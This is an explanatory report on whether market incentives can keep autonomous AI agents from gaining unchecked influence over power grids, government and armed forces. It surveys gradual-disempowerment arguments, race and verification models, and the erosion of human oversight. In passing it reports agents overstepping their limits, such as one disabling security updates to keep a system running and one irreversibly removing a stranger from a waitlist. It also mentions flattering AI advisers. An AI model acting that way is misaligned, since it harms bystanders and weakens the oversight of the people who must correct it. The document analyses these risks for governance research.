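# Can market incentives keep autonomous AI systems from gaining unchecked influence over critical societal systems?

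## What is being asked, and the terms it uses

Autonomous AI systems are programs that act towards a goal with little or no human supervision. Companies and public bodies have begun to use them in infrastructure, defence and government, and AI governance researchers disagree about what will keep them under human control there. Some expect commercial pressure to keep firms careful, since careless firms lose customers, pay damages and struggle to get insurance. Others expect the same pressure to lead firms to remove people from decisions, because people are slow and expensive.

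### A decision in a control room

A company that runs a high-voltage electricity grid could face this dispute on a windy evening. Suppose one line is carrying close to its safe limit. If it trips, its power shifts onto neighbouring lines, which may overload and trip in turn. An AI agent computes within seconds that opening one switch and turning down one wind farm would relieve the line, but the engineer on duty needs five minutes to check the plan. The company has to decide whether the agent may act without her approval.

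Faster responses can save a grid company money. If the company must wait for a human check, it keeps a wide safety margin on every line, so it turns away cheap wind power and pays for more expensive plants nearer the cities. With a faster response, it can send more power through the same lines. The company, the wind farm's owner and the firm that sells the agent all gain, and customers may see some of the saving in their bills. The pressure to act faster already exists. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026), from the Dutch grid operator TenneT and Delft University of Technology, describes more frequent congestion and narrower safety margins as renewable power grows, which makes timely decisions harder.

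How much money automation saves depends on the task. *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid*, from the American research institute RAND, summarises work in which RAND researchers modelled one bitterly cold week in Europe. In the model, software that adjusted heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10 percent. Automatic control of wind turbines saved almost nothing.

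If the agent makes a mistake that causes a blackout, people and organisations outside the company bear most of the loss. A hospital runs on its backup generator, a cold store throws away its food, and a neighbouring grid has to handle the disturbance. The company loses some revenue and perhaps pays a fine.

The people who can reverse the decision change over time. That evening, the engineer can override the agent if she notices soon enough. A year later, her managers can withdraw its permission. Ten years later, they may no longer be able to do so safely, because the engineers who could run the grid by hand have retired and the lines carry loads that are safe only because the agent responds so quickly.

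Ordinary practice has not reached this point. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies in six other countries issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. This guidance places large language models (the text-generating systems behind most current agents) mainly in the business offices of infrastructure companies, with narrower predictive models nearer the machinery. But practice is moving closer to this point. Eurelectric's page *Enline* (2026) describes a vendor's product that runs a control room's analysis software and briefs the operators. According to AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*, a US national laboratory and Amazon are testing AI tools that could help operators decide where to cut power during a wildfire.

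### Agents, delegation and oversight

*Critical societal systems* are the institutions and networks a society cannot do without: finance, energy, health care, courts, welfare, defence and public administration. Only some of these are markets. A court, for example, has no competitors, so commercial incentives affect it only through the firms that sell it software and its need to stay within budget.

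An *AI agent* is an AI system that receives a goal, plans, and takes actions with limited or no human supervision. Its ability to act distinguishes it from a chatbot. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from the cyber agencies of Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives "minimise downtime for this server" as a typical goal and lists the permissions that let an agent operate other software as one of its parts. Official counts of "AI" usually cover far more than agents. New York's utility regulator includes any machine-based system that makes predictions or recommendations, so a program that forecasts tomorrow's demand counts even if it doesn't control any equipment.

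*Delegation* means giving an AI system the authority to make or carry out decisions that people used to make. This authority can be partial. Databricks, a software company that sells to utilities, describes a progression for the grid in which operators first approve each recommendation, then let the agent handle routine cases and flag unusual ones, and eventually let it act alone within set limits. The company calls a jump to full automation today "premature and potentially dangerous". *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how engineers build such systems, points out that autonomy is a setting in the software around the model, which an organisation can adjust for each task and tool. An organisation can therefore delegate more without buying anything, and a manager could hand over a good deal of authority in an afternoon without anyone outside the organisation knowing.

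*Human oversight* means that people approve an AI system's decisions one by one, or watch it and step in when needed. The same review describes three common arrangements: the agent pauses for approval before any consequential action, acts and then submits the result for inspection, or runs freely and stops only when a risk signal appears, such as an irreversible operation. The grid engineer's job is very different under each, and under the third she sees only what the software's designers thought to flag.

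A person in the loop can also fail. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a review of agents that run computer networks, lists fatigue, time pressure, misplaced trust, unclear responsibility, and automation bias (the habit of accepting what a machine proposes) as causes. Long periods of correct operation make the problem worse because the reviewer stops expecting errors. Cost can also lead to *unverified deployment*, the use of AI work that is cheap to produce but too expensive for people to check. A company can drift into this even while people still sign every form.

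*Unchecked influence*, finally, is power over outcomes that no person or institution can in practice review, correct or withdraw. The words "in practice" matter because a right to switch the agent off is no check if using it would black out a city. An agent whose reasoning nobody understands is still under a check if the company can remove it at short notice and carry on. The definition does not require hostile intent. The five-country guidance gives the example of an agent that has the goal of maximising a system's uptime and disables security updates because they need reboots. How serious this is depends on whether anyone finds out and can undo it.

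### Use, dependence and influence that nobody can correct

People who argue about AI in critical systems often slide between separate conditions, and much of the disagreement comes from the sliding.

Wide use should be the easiest to establish. In September 2026 New York's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations. In Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, Con Edison, which serves New York City, says it uses AI for customer service, inspections and spotting failing equipment. The state's public power authority uses AI to analyse drone data about vegetation. A utility could list many such uses and still have complete human control over its operations.

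An organisation becomes dependent on an AI system when it can no longer stop using it without serious harm. The New York regulators cited a "growing dependency" among their reasons for the order. CISA and its partners say dependence develops as staff who rely on AI lose the manual skills they would need during a failure and miss safety information that the AI missed. A fair test would be to turn the system off for a week and see what stops working. A survey of how many firms have "adopted" AI would not show this, and neither would an inventory.

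A society can depend heavily on a system and still be able to correct it. Modern societies depend on the electricity grid about as much as on anything, yet engineers still repair and rebuild it, and regulators and courts fine its operators. Influence becomes unchecked only when people who object to what a system does can no longer change its behaviour or replace it. Dependence makes this more likely, because objecting puts more at risk. But evidence for the earlier conditions does not show that people have lost this ability or will lose it.

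### Who pays for a mistake

*Market incentives* are the rewards and penalties a firm faces from customers, rivals, investors, insurers and damages claims. Economists have several standard explanations of how these incentives can fail, and the later arguments rely on them.

An *externality* is a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. If a grid company buys an AI agent and the agent causes a blackout, households lose the food in their freezers, but the price the company paid for the agent does not include that loss.

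A *race to the bottom* is competition in which each firm reduces its safety effort because its rivals do, though all would prefer that everyone did more. For example, two makers of power-grid software might both want to test for a year, but each might ship after three months for fear that the other will.

A firm is *judgment-proof* when its assets are smaller than the damage it could cause. Suppose a start-up worth $20 million sells an agent that could cause a $2 billion blackout. A court can take at most $20 million, so the threat of a lawsuit gives the firm little reason to care about damage beyond that amount.

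*Moral hazard* is the reduced incentive to take care when someone else bears the loss. A utility that is fully insured against outages, or expects the state to rescue it, has less reason to pay an engineer to watch the AI agent at night.

Externalities from AI agents already exist on a small scale. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes how an AI assistant asked to reserve gym classes removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo it. The person who lost the place had no dealings with the assistant or its maker. RAND's researchers found something similar in thousands of simulated runs of a power grid. As more of the grid's operators used AI, the performance of the whole grid began to decline, because operators who had not bought it struggled to respond to moves they did not expect. No real grid has shown this effect. A related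 danger is *correlated failure*, in which many users suffer harm at once because they depend on the same AI model.

Firms lose business more readily for harming paying customers than for harming outsiders, because the injured person has to notice the harm, trace it to the firm, and have something to withhold. A customer who receives a wrong bill knows who sent it and can refuse to pay or decline to renew. Someone harmed by a blackout that the firm's software caused has no contract with the firm to cancel. He can sue if the law gives him a claim, but he must prove which software caused the failure, and if he lost only a few hundred dollars, the case costs more than it returns. A thousand such people may together have lost far more than any customer, yet the firm's sales might not fall at all.

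Customers find it hard to put market pressure on electric utilities because most households cannot choose whose wires reach their home. A regulator stands in for the missing competition, but neither it nor anyone else can penalise a utility for handing control to an AI system without knowing that it has done so. In October 2026 Connecticut's attorney general and consumer counsel asked the state's utility authority for an inquiry into AI use, with details of each system and its level of human oversight. WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026) reports that the attorney general's office knew utilities were using AI, but the extent was not public.

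### The claim, and what "prevent" means

This report examines the claim that market incentives will not prevent AI agents from gaining unchecked influence over critical societal systems. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) put forward a strong version, in which competition drives the handover of control to AI and people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any sudden takeover. A weaker version is only that markets will fail to stop a handover caused by other forces. One answer is that markets suffice, because customers, insurers and damages claims make recklessness expensive. Another is that regulation is needed, through binding rules, licences and inspections. Joel Thayer argues for this in the Washington Examiner's *Trusting the market on AI isn’t conservative. It’s dangerous* (2026), against those who would leave AI to the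 market. A third answer relies on *firm-level governance*, meaning a company's own rules, boards, safety frameworks and commitments that limit what it builds or deploys. These categories overlap. For example, damages claims count here as a market incentive because they cost the firm money, but they exist only where legislators and courts have created them.

"Prevent" can mean at least three things, and an answer that fits one may fail for another.

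Keeping AI systems from gaining unchecked influence can mean handing over control more slowly. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advises organisations to deploy agents incrementally and to limit them to low-risk tasks. This gives organisations time to find errors, though AI systems may still end up with as much influence as they would have gained from a fast handover.

Keeping an AI system's influence in check can mean keeping the handover of control reversible. CISA and its partners ask for ways to return a process to conventional automation or manual control, performance thresholds below which the AI gives up control, and contracts that let the operator disable a vendor's AI features. All of this costs money even in years when nothing goes wrong. A grid company would be paying engineers to practise a job that its AI agent does every day, while a rival might avoid that expense.

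It can also mean keeping AI out of particular sectors or decisions altogether. The same agencies come close to this when they say that large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for industrial equipment. Such an exclusion is easier to check than a promise of reversibility, but it gives up any benefit of using AI there. All of these documents are guidance, so a company can ignore them without breaking the law.

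Each meaning requires different evidence. If market incentives only have to slow the handover to AI, a few years of cautious purchasing would count in their favour. Showing that they keep the handover reversible would require evidence that firms pay to maintain the skills and alternatives they would need to stop relying on AI, even though they hope never to use them.

The available evidence consists of economic models, laboratory experiments on competition, the record of earlier automation, accounts of how companies use agents now, insurance contracts, the conduct of AI developers, statutes, and surveys of experts and firms. None of it is a direct observation of the final outcome. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap when they write about institutions' reliance on human labour and thought: "we have never seen its absence". Researchers can test only the steps that would lead to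 that outcome, and some of those remain almost untested. The review of network-operations agents searched for long-term studies devoted to how human operators perform alongside a working agent, and found none.

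## The argument that competition hands control to AI systems

Much of the writing on AI catastrophe before 2025 imagined either people misusing AI or AI systems acting against their makers. In January 2025 Kulveit and colleagues argued that, even without either, organisations would replace people with AI wherever it was cheaper or better, and people would then lose the influence that comes from institutions needing them.

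The argument has six claims. Some can be checked against the world today and others only by reasoning, so it helps to sort them by type, which Kulveit and colleagues do not do.

| Claim | Type of claim | Does it need AI that can do nearly all human work? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Economies, states and cultures serve human preferences fairly well, but nothing guarantees this. | Empirical | No |
| 2. Deliberate choices, such as votes and purchases, keep them that way, and so does their need for human work and thought. | Empirical | No |
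| 3. If they need people less, both kinds of control weaken. | Conceptual, with some historical support | Not for some weakening, but yes for a near-total loss |
| 4. Where institutions already reward harmful results, AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do. | Empirical | No |
| 5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. | Empirical | No |
| 6. Together these changes could leave people unable to command resources or influence outcomes. | Prediction | Yes |

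### Control by choosing and control by being needed

People steer institutions deliberately when they vote, strike, boycott a company or choose one product over another. Kulveit and colleagues call this explicit control. Implicit control works without anyone intending it. A grid company needs engineers, so it pays them, and an engineer who thinks a plan will kill someone can refuse to carry it out. Her wages also give other companies a reason to make what she wants. The US economy still consists mostly of people producing things for other people. Consumer spending is about 70 percent of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60 percent for over a century.

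Governments need people too, as taxpayers, clerks and soldiers. Even a dictator needs guards who will follow orders. Kulveit and colleagues argue that public schooling and political rights spread in large part because states wanted educated workers and motivated armies. Their best evidence for what happens when governments need people less is the *rentier state*, a country whose government relies more on oil or similar income than on taxes. Such governments can be less responsive to their citizens and buy the loyalty of elites and the army.

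Rentier states support the claim that people lose influence when a government needs them less. But all these states still employ human police and civil servants, so they cannot show what would happen if a government needed almost no people. The effect also varies. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, though it kept taxing its citizens.

Norway's example supports the objection that explicit control may be enough, and that people could keep their votes and shares after nobody needs their labour. The reply is that votes and shares depend on people who enforce them. A government that ignored an election today would need judges, officials and soldiers to go along with it, and some would refuse. If AI systems did those jobs, there might be nobody able to refuse. I find no gap in this reasoning, but it applies fully only when AI systems have replaced nearly all of these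 people, since an army that has automated a third of its work still has plenty of soldiers who can disobey.

### Four reasons to hand over decisions

Kulveit and colleagues give four reasons why firms would replace people, the main one being competitive pressure. They expect that AI systems will eventually make better and faster decisions about investment, supply chains and resource use, so a firm that keeps close human oversight would fall behind one that does not. Economists have formal models of such competition, but whether removing people gives an advantage depends on the task, as it did in RAND's model of a cold week in Europe.

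Competition also favours AI systems because they are easier to scale than a human workforce. Training an engineer takes years, while a firm can copy a trained AI system for the cost of the computers that run it. Investors therefore have reason to prefer businesses that grow by adding computers. However, *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, points out that much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, so AI developers may have to learn each sector, and sometimes each company, separately. A copied model would lack, for example, an engineer's twenty years of experience with a particular grid. This slows the spread of AI, although a company that has captured such knowledge once can reuse it at every site it owns.

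Governments also treat people and machines differently. An employer pays payroll taxes on its workers and must meet rules on wages and working conditions, which don't apply to AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor note that most high-risk sectors do have rules that apply whether or not a firm uses AI, such as the US Food and Drug Administration's supervision of medical devices, so Kulveit and colleagues overstate the difference when they say AI systems operate in a "regulatory vacuum". But a hospital that replaces a nurse with software no longer pays payroll tax on the nurse, even if the software needs approval.

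The last reason is that people stop investing in human skills. If they expect AI to take over a task, students avoid the field and firms stop training beginners, even before AI can do the work. The resulting shortage of skilled people makes AI more necessary. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) describes the same process in organisations that take immediate savings from AI while cutting the junior jobs through which people become experts. Training takes years, and a firm that pays for it may lose the trainee to a rival that does not, so the shortage may persist even if it raises experts' pay. Of the four reasons, this one depends least on what AI can do, because managers only have to believe that automation is coming.

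The pressure can also start before AI agents can work alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous agents. If those teams win business while their work reflects human values less well, institutions could drift away from those values even while people still hold every job. Researchers could test this now by comparing what people produce with and without an AI assistant.

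### Would owners and customers pay to keep control?

Company owners don't want to lose control of their companies, and customers don't want to be harmed, so one would expect both to pay for human control of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that market forces will be the main driver of such control, because they think poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be good business.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is self-driving cars. Waymo deployed its cars cautiously and has the best safety record of the four companies they compare. Cruise moved faster, had worse results, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Narayanan and Kapoor think poor safety helped cause these failures.

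I think the example supports a weaker conclusion. Regulators revoked Cruise's licence, so the market was not working alone. A crash is also easy to trace to the car that caused it. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with social media, where researchers still dispute what harm recommendation systems do, and where market forces were arguably not enough to make the companies careful. A blackout that begins with several companies' software responding to one another may be closer to the social media case than to a car crash.

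A more general reply does not depend on anyone being ignorant or careless. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), written mainly by the researcher Katja Grace, argues that a person could know an AI system is dangerous, care about the danger and still use it. Suppose someone needs a lawyer, and a human charges $10,000 while an AI system charges $100. The client believes that hiring such systems is gradually disempowering humanity, and she cares about this. But hiring one herself would add very little to the problem, and avoiding that small addition would cost her $9,900.

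Grace's other example is a person deciding whether to release the largest AI model so far. He thinks there is a 1 percent chance that this is the model that threatens humanity. Calling off the project would badly damage his career. In symbols, which AI Impacts does not use, let *C* be the value he places on his career, *V* the value he places on humanity's future, and *p* the chance that the model is the dangerous one. If calling it off would cost him the whole of *C*, he releases the model when

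*pV* < *C*.

If *p* is 1 percent, he calls off the project only if he values humanity's future more than a hundred times as much as his career. In Grace's example, he values it less than ten times as much, so he goes ahead.

Rivals give him even less reason to stop. If there is a probability *q* that someone else will release an equally dangerous model anyway, his restraint removes only (1 − *q*)*pV* of expected harm. With *q* at 90 percent, he would have to value humanity's future a thousand times as much as his career to stop.

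This conceptual argument shows that the incentive can persist even when people fully understand the danger, but not how many people would act on it. It also applies only when most of the harm falls on others or arrives much later. A grid company that loses control of its own switches suffers immediately, and I expect it would pay a lot to avoid that. The same company may be one of a thousand whose choices leave a country without engineers who can run a grid by hand. It bears very little of that harm, so it has little reason to pay to prevent it.

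Staying in control of AI systems can also become more expensive over time. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours describes a scenario in which firms that adopt AI early do well, so their competitors copy them. Years later, a board tries to change direction against its AI system's advice, and the share price falls because the system had the better strategy. The board still has the legal right to overrule the AI, but doing so has become very expensive. A board that would accept the financial loss of keeping control today might not accept the larger loss later.

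### How quickly high-stakes sectors change

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that organisations will quickly hand important decisions to AI. They collected about 50 examples of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as tools that forecast crime or child maltreatment. Most still used simple, decades-old statistical methods, largely because organisations find it hard to test complex models for safety.

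The medical software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis, so the tool had been learning from the diagnosis it was supposed to predict.

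Earlier technologies also spread slowly. Factories gained little productivity from electricity until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because owners had to rearrange the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades too, with more and more people employed to supervise it. They also expect regulators to respond to failures. After automated trading apparently contributed to the "flash crash" of 2010, for example, regulators introduced new curbs on trading.

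Much of this evidence concerns software that makes predictions, and all of it dates from early 2025 or before. It is less informative about agents that act, and newer data are needed to judge how companies use them. Slow adoption is also compatible with the account of Kulveit and colleagues, who describe a gradual process, so a handover that took thirty years would still fit. Slow adoption helps only if people use the time to respond. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a detailed critique posted on an online forum, argues that they would, because they would see the problem developing, understand it better than anyone can today and have powerful AI to help them.

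Narayanan and Kapoor concede that requiring a human to approve every AI decision usually either turns the human into a rubber stamp or "is outcompeted by a less safe solution". So both sides expect competition to wear away the closest form of human oversight, and they disagree mainly about the controls that remain. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on audits, monitoring that calls in a person when something looks wrong, limits on what each system can access, and automatic cut-outs. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to work too quickly and at too large a scale for people to oversee closely. For the electricity grid, the practical question is whether a handful of engineers with good alarms and cut-outs can stop an AI agent before it does serious damage, and the answer may be different for a court.

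Slow adoption of AI could also turn into refusal. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that several gradual scenarios, including this one, assume AI keeps improving without interruption. In one of them, people never challenge the AI systems that organise their society. People often challenge machines that harm them, so anyone who leaves strikes, lawsuits and elections out of a forecast has to explain why they would fail.

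### AI systems that do what their owners want

An AI system is *aligned* if it reliably does what its *principals* want, meaning the people or organisations it acts for. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* mainly objects that it is hard to see how principals would lose control if very capable AI systems were aligned. It accepts that most people could lose power, but argues that a small group of owners, executives and officials would keep it. In its view, the convincing versions of the argument either need misaligned AI or end with power concentrated among a few people.

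The economic part of the objection is that people could still receive income from AI if human labour became worthless. They would stop earning wages, but some would still own land, shares and computers. Income from AI would go to those owners, and aligned AI systems could invest it for them. Even if AI systems earned wages of their own, competition between copies might push those wages down to the cost of running the copies. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50 percent and give the money to people.

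One of the paper's authors replied that property is only as secure as the state that enforces it. Today someone who loses her savings can still work, but in this future almost everyone would be in the position of a pensioner, who may go hungry if he loses his pension. Another reply noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to buy shares in the leading private AI companies. Another commenter answered that the same rules would bar most AI systems too, so they give AI no advantage over people. I think that's right. The rules would favour the humans who are allowed to invest, which brings the argument back to concentrated human power.

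The political part of the dispute is about whom a government's AI serves. If it serves the president personally, the country is heading toward dictatorship. The author replies that if it serves the state as an institution, officials may end up signing whatever it prepares, much like the British king, in whose name the state collects taxes that he can no longer spend as he likes.

Another commenter pointed out a weakness in the comparison. The English kings' loss of power resembles a forcible takeover more than an unnoticed drift. Parliament's side executed Charles I and overthrew James II, and later monarchs gave way with those examples in mind.

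A stronger reply is that even if researchers learn to build aligned AI, firms may not choose the safest version because it may perform worse or cost more. Another contributor on the paper's side expects this trade-off to be severe, with competition keeping firms from using the alignment methods they have. The critic also tried to make the best case against the critique, in which companies sell AI systems that flatter users because customers prefer them, and eventually nobody has an adviser who will tell them they are losing control. The critic found this more convincing than expected but still unlikely. With no model or data, the critic guessed that the disempowerment of all humans despite aligned AI is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

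I think the objection seriously weakens the sixth claim, that humanity as a whole loses influence, but it does much less to show that the public would keep its influence. If a few owners could still switch off the AI systems that run a country's grid and banks, the systems' influence would not be completely unchecked, but everyone else would have no practical way to correct those systems.

What people need to control also matters. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) offers a framework in which humanity keeps control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. A patient does not guide the surgeon's hand, but she can refuse the operation or find another surgeon. Delegating to AI could be similar. If the AI is good at its job, people may get more of what they want than if they decided themselves. But the patient's control depends on having another surgeon available.

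### From economic power to political power

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than today but have a shrinking share of economic influence. Suppose household spending doubles while the economy grows twentyfold. Household spending would then fall from 70 percent of the economy to 7 percent, and most businesses would have little reason to care what households want. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs. AI businesses might outbid them for land and energy, or companies might stop maintaining the supply chains that produce food and other goods for humans.

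Relative disempowerment could begin with partial automation, while absolute disempowerment requires AI to replace nearly all human work and redistribution to fail. Neither has to be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes losing influence from losing every realistic means of regaining it, and notes that people could keep formal authority after losing both. Evidence that people have lost some influence therefore does not establish that the loss is permanent.

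Politics could speed up the process. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of those profits on lobbying, campaign donations and media to win friendlier laws, which then let them replace more workers and earn more. Kulveit and colleagues point to the tobacco industry, which for decades used its wealth to shape policy and public attitudes. Even without bribes, politicians tend to protect the industries that make their regions prosperous.

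The obvious remedy is for the state to tax AI companies and support everyone else. But citizens who used to fund the government would then depend on it for their income, so it would gain power over them just as it stopped needing their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this a shifted burden. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that the state could instead give every person capital and require by law that they invest it and spend only the returns. Their income would then not depend on a new political decision every year. A later government could still change the law, but it would have to take property away from voters, which is usually harder than letting a benefit shrink.

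States can change the rules under which firms compete, and often have. Narayanan and Kapoor list races to the bottom on safety in American clothing factories, meatpacking, steamboats, mining and aviation. In each, companies could push the consequences of poor safety onto workers or customers, and regulation ended the race by making the companies bear them. This is the best historical evidence on either side, because it covers several industries and shows that regulation worked.

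Kulveit and colleagues reply that rules limiting AI would mostly be stopgaps. The more money a rule costs firms, the more reason they have to get around it, and countries that restrict AI may fall behind countries that do not. Their second claim also suggests that regulation may fail, because the states that reformed meatpacking and mining needed workers and voters, and a state that needed neither might not bother. But that difference matters only after AI has replaced much of the workforce, so it gives no reason to expect regulation to fail in the next few years.

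International competition is harder to dismiss. The critic thinks leaders could handle it, since only a few states and companies are at the front of AI development and they deal with one another repeatedly. Each can respond to a broken promise by withdrawing its own cooperation, which gives the others a reason to keep their promises. The paper's side replied that the parties would also have to agree on how to share the gains, and there is no obviously correct way to divide them.

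### Armed forces

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the same argument, with a military ending. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt a former head of Google, and Wang the founder of a company that supplied training data for AI. The paper describes an "erosion of control" in which managers first let AI write emails, later let it supervise departments, and then need more AI to keep up with the pace it has set. People lose the skills to take over again. Eventually, switching the systems off would take away people's livelihoods, much as shutting down the power grid would.

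Hendrycks and colleagues extend this argument to defence. A force without AI would lose to one that had it, so a government could not remove AI from its military without endangering the country. Here the pressure comes from a rival army more than from a market. A grid company that keeps its engineers may lose profits, but its regulator can protect it by requiring every company to keep theirs, whereas no regulator can impose a similar rule on a hostile state.

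Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude military AI from their case for slow adoption, so it offers little help there. They note that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, where an accident mainly harms the country that built the station.

Commanders have a strong reason to keep control, since a weapon they can't control may be worse than none. States have also accepted strict limits on risk before. Hendrycks and colleagues recount that when Manhattan Project scientists worried that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million. They fear that officials in an AI race would tolerate far worse odds, perhaps a more than 10 percent chance of losing control, if the alternative were falling behind an enemy. That warning is about a race to have AI systems build better AI systems, so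 it supports the point about battlefield delegation only by analogy. They also describe how control could erode, but give no data on any army that has become unable to do without AI.

Such data would be hard to collect. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control may shrink in steps too small to notice until commanders have given up their authority. Gradual disempowerment has no formal definition yet, even for military systems alone. The paper proposes developing one, then tracking the same military forces over several years to detect the loss of control before its worst effects.

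## Economic models of racing and of unverified deployment

The claim that competition pushes people to take less care is hard to check when it is stated only in words. Economic models make it exact, so anyone can see which assumption produces which result. Some models describe developers racing to build an AI system first, and others describe companies using AI work that nobody has checked. Because the equations contain no measurements, they can show when the pressure would arise, but not how strong it is in any real industry.

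### A race to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety precautions *s*, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

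In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. They call *e* enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Companies can have high enmity without disliking each other. For example, *e* is 1 if the second maker of power-grid software to reach the market would sell nothing, and lower if the two could share the market.

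Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. When μ is large, differences in skill mostly decide the race, so a team gains little by cutting corners. When μ is close to 0, cutting corners decides the race, so the teams take no precautions.

Suppose that none of the *n* teams knows any team's capability, even its own. They all choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Now let one team reduce its safety by a small amount ε:

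- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in a rival's place is worth *se* to the team, so it gains ε*se*/μ.
- If it would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/*n*, a disaster is now more likely by ε. That costs it ε/*n*.

Teams reduce safety to *s* = μ/(*en*), where any further cut would do them more harm than good. If μ is at least *en*, they choose complete safety. These choices form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Adding rivals makes the equilibrium more dangerous because a team that will probably lose anyway has less to fear from its own carelessness.

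Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when every team knows everyone's. With μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

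The race is more dangerous when teams know their own or each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to skip precautions to improve its chances. If all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, but it takes fewer precautions when the second team is close behind, because otherwise the second team could overtake it by skipping precautions.

Fewer competitors usually means less danger, so Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge. But when each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats many others. With *e* = 0.5 and μ = 5, the chance of disaster is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five.

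The racers in this model suffer from a disaster as much as anyone, so the danger does not come from an externality. Companies might still race even if they bore all the harm from their own mistakes, which is a stronger result than the usual complaint that firms leave others to bear it.

But the score *c* − *s* also builds in the assumption that safety only slows a team down. The model leaves out customers. If grid companies tested software before buying it and rejected anything unreliable, precautions would help a maker win, and the race could increase safety. The model also has one race with one winner, while a software maker sells to the same utilities year after year and can lose them after a failure. The model therefore fits a contest to build the first transformative AI system much better than the ordinary trade in AI agents.

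### Rivals who copy what works

In later, evolutionary models, competitors learn by copying strategies that earn more, so successful behaviour spreads even if nobody works out the best response. Han and colleagues applied this method to AI races from 2020 onwards, and Cimpeanu and colleagues followed in 2022. Armstrong and colleagues had no regulator in their model. According to Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, the evolutionary work shows that regulation and other incentives can change how common unsafe development becomes.

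Fernández Domingos and Han add a small model in which two developers choose between safe and unsafe work in every round. Safe work moves a developer forward one step, while unsafe work moves it one and a half steps and gives a higher immediate payoff. Each unsafe choice also raises the chance, up to a fixed maximum, that the developer suffers a setback if it wins or ties.

When players reliably copy success, the maximum risk determines which strategy does best. At 10 percent, developers that always work unsafely take over. At 60 percent, the most common strategy is to start unsafely and then respond to the rival's last move. At 90 percent, it is to start safely and then respond in the same way. A regulator or court that made failure more expensive for the developer would move it up this scale. This applies only to penalties the developer bears, since harm to outsiders doesn't affect anyone's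 payoff in the game. When people played the same game in an experiment, their choices followed the level of risk less closely.

### What people can afford to check

Models of races between developers explain little about what happens after a grid company has bought an agent. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, start from the company that uses AI. They argue that AI is making work cheap to produce while people's capacity to check that work grows slowly, if at all.

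They number all tasks from *i* = 0, the easiest to automate, to *i* = 1, the hardest. The cost of having AI do task *i* is

c_A(i) = i / K_C.

K_C is the scale of automation, meaning computing power multiplied by the knowledge that AI systems can reuse. If K_C doubles, every task costs half as much to automate.

The cost of having a person verify the result is

c_H(i) = w · t_fb(i) / S_nm.

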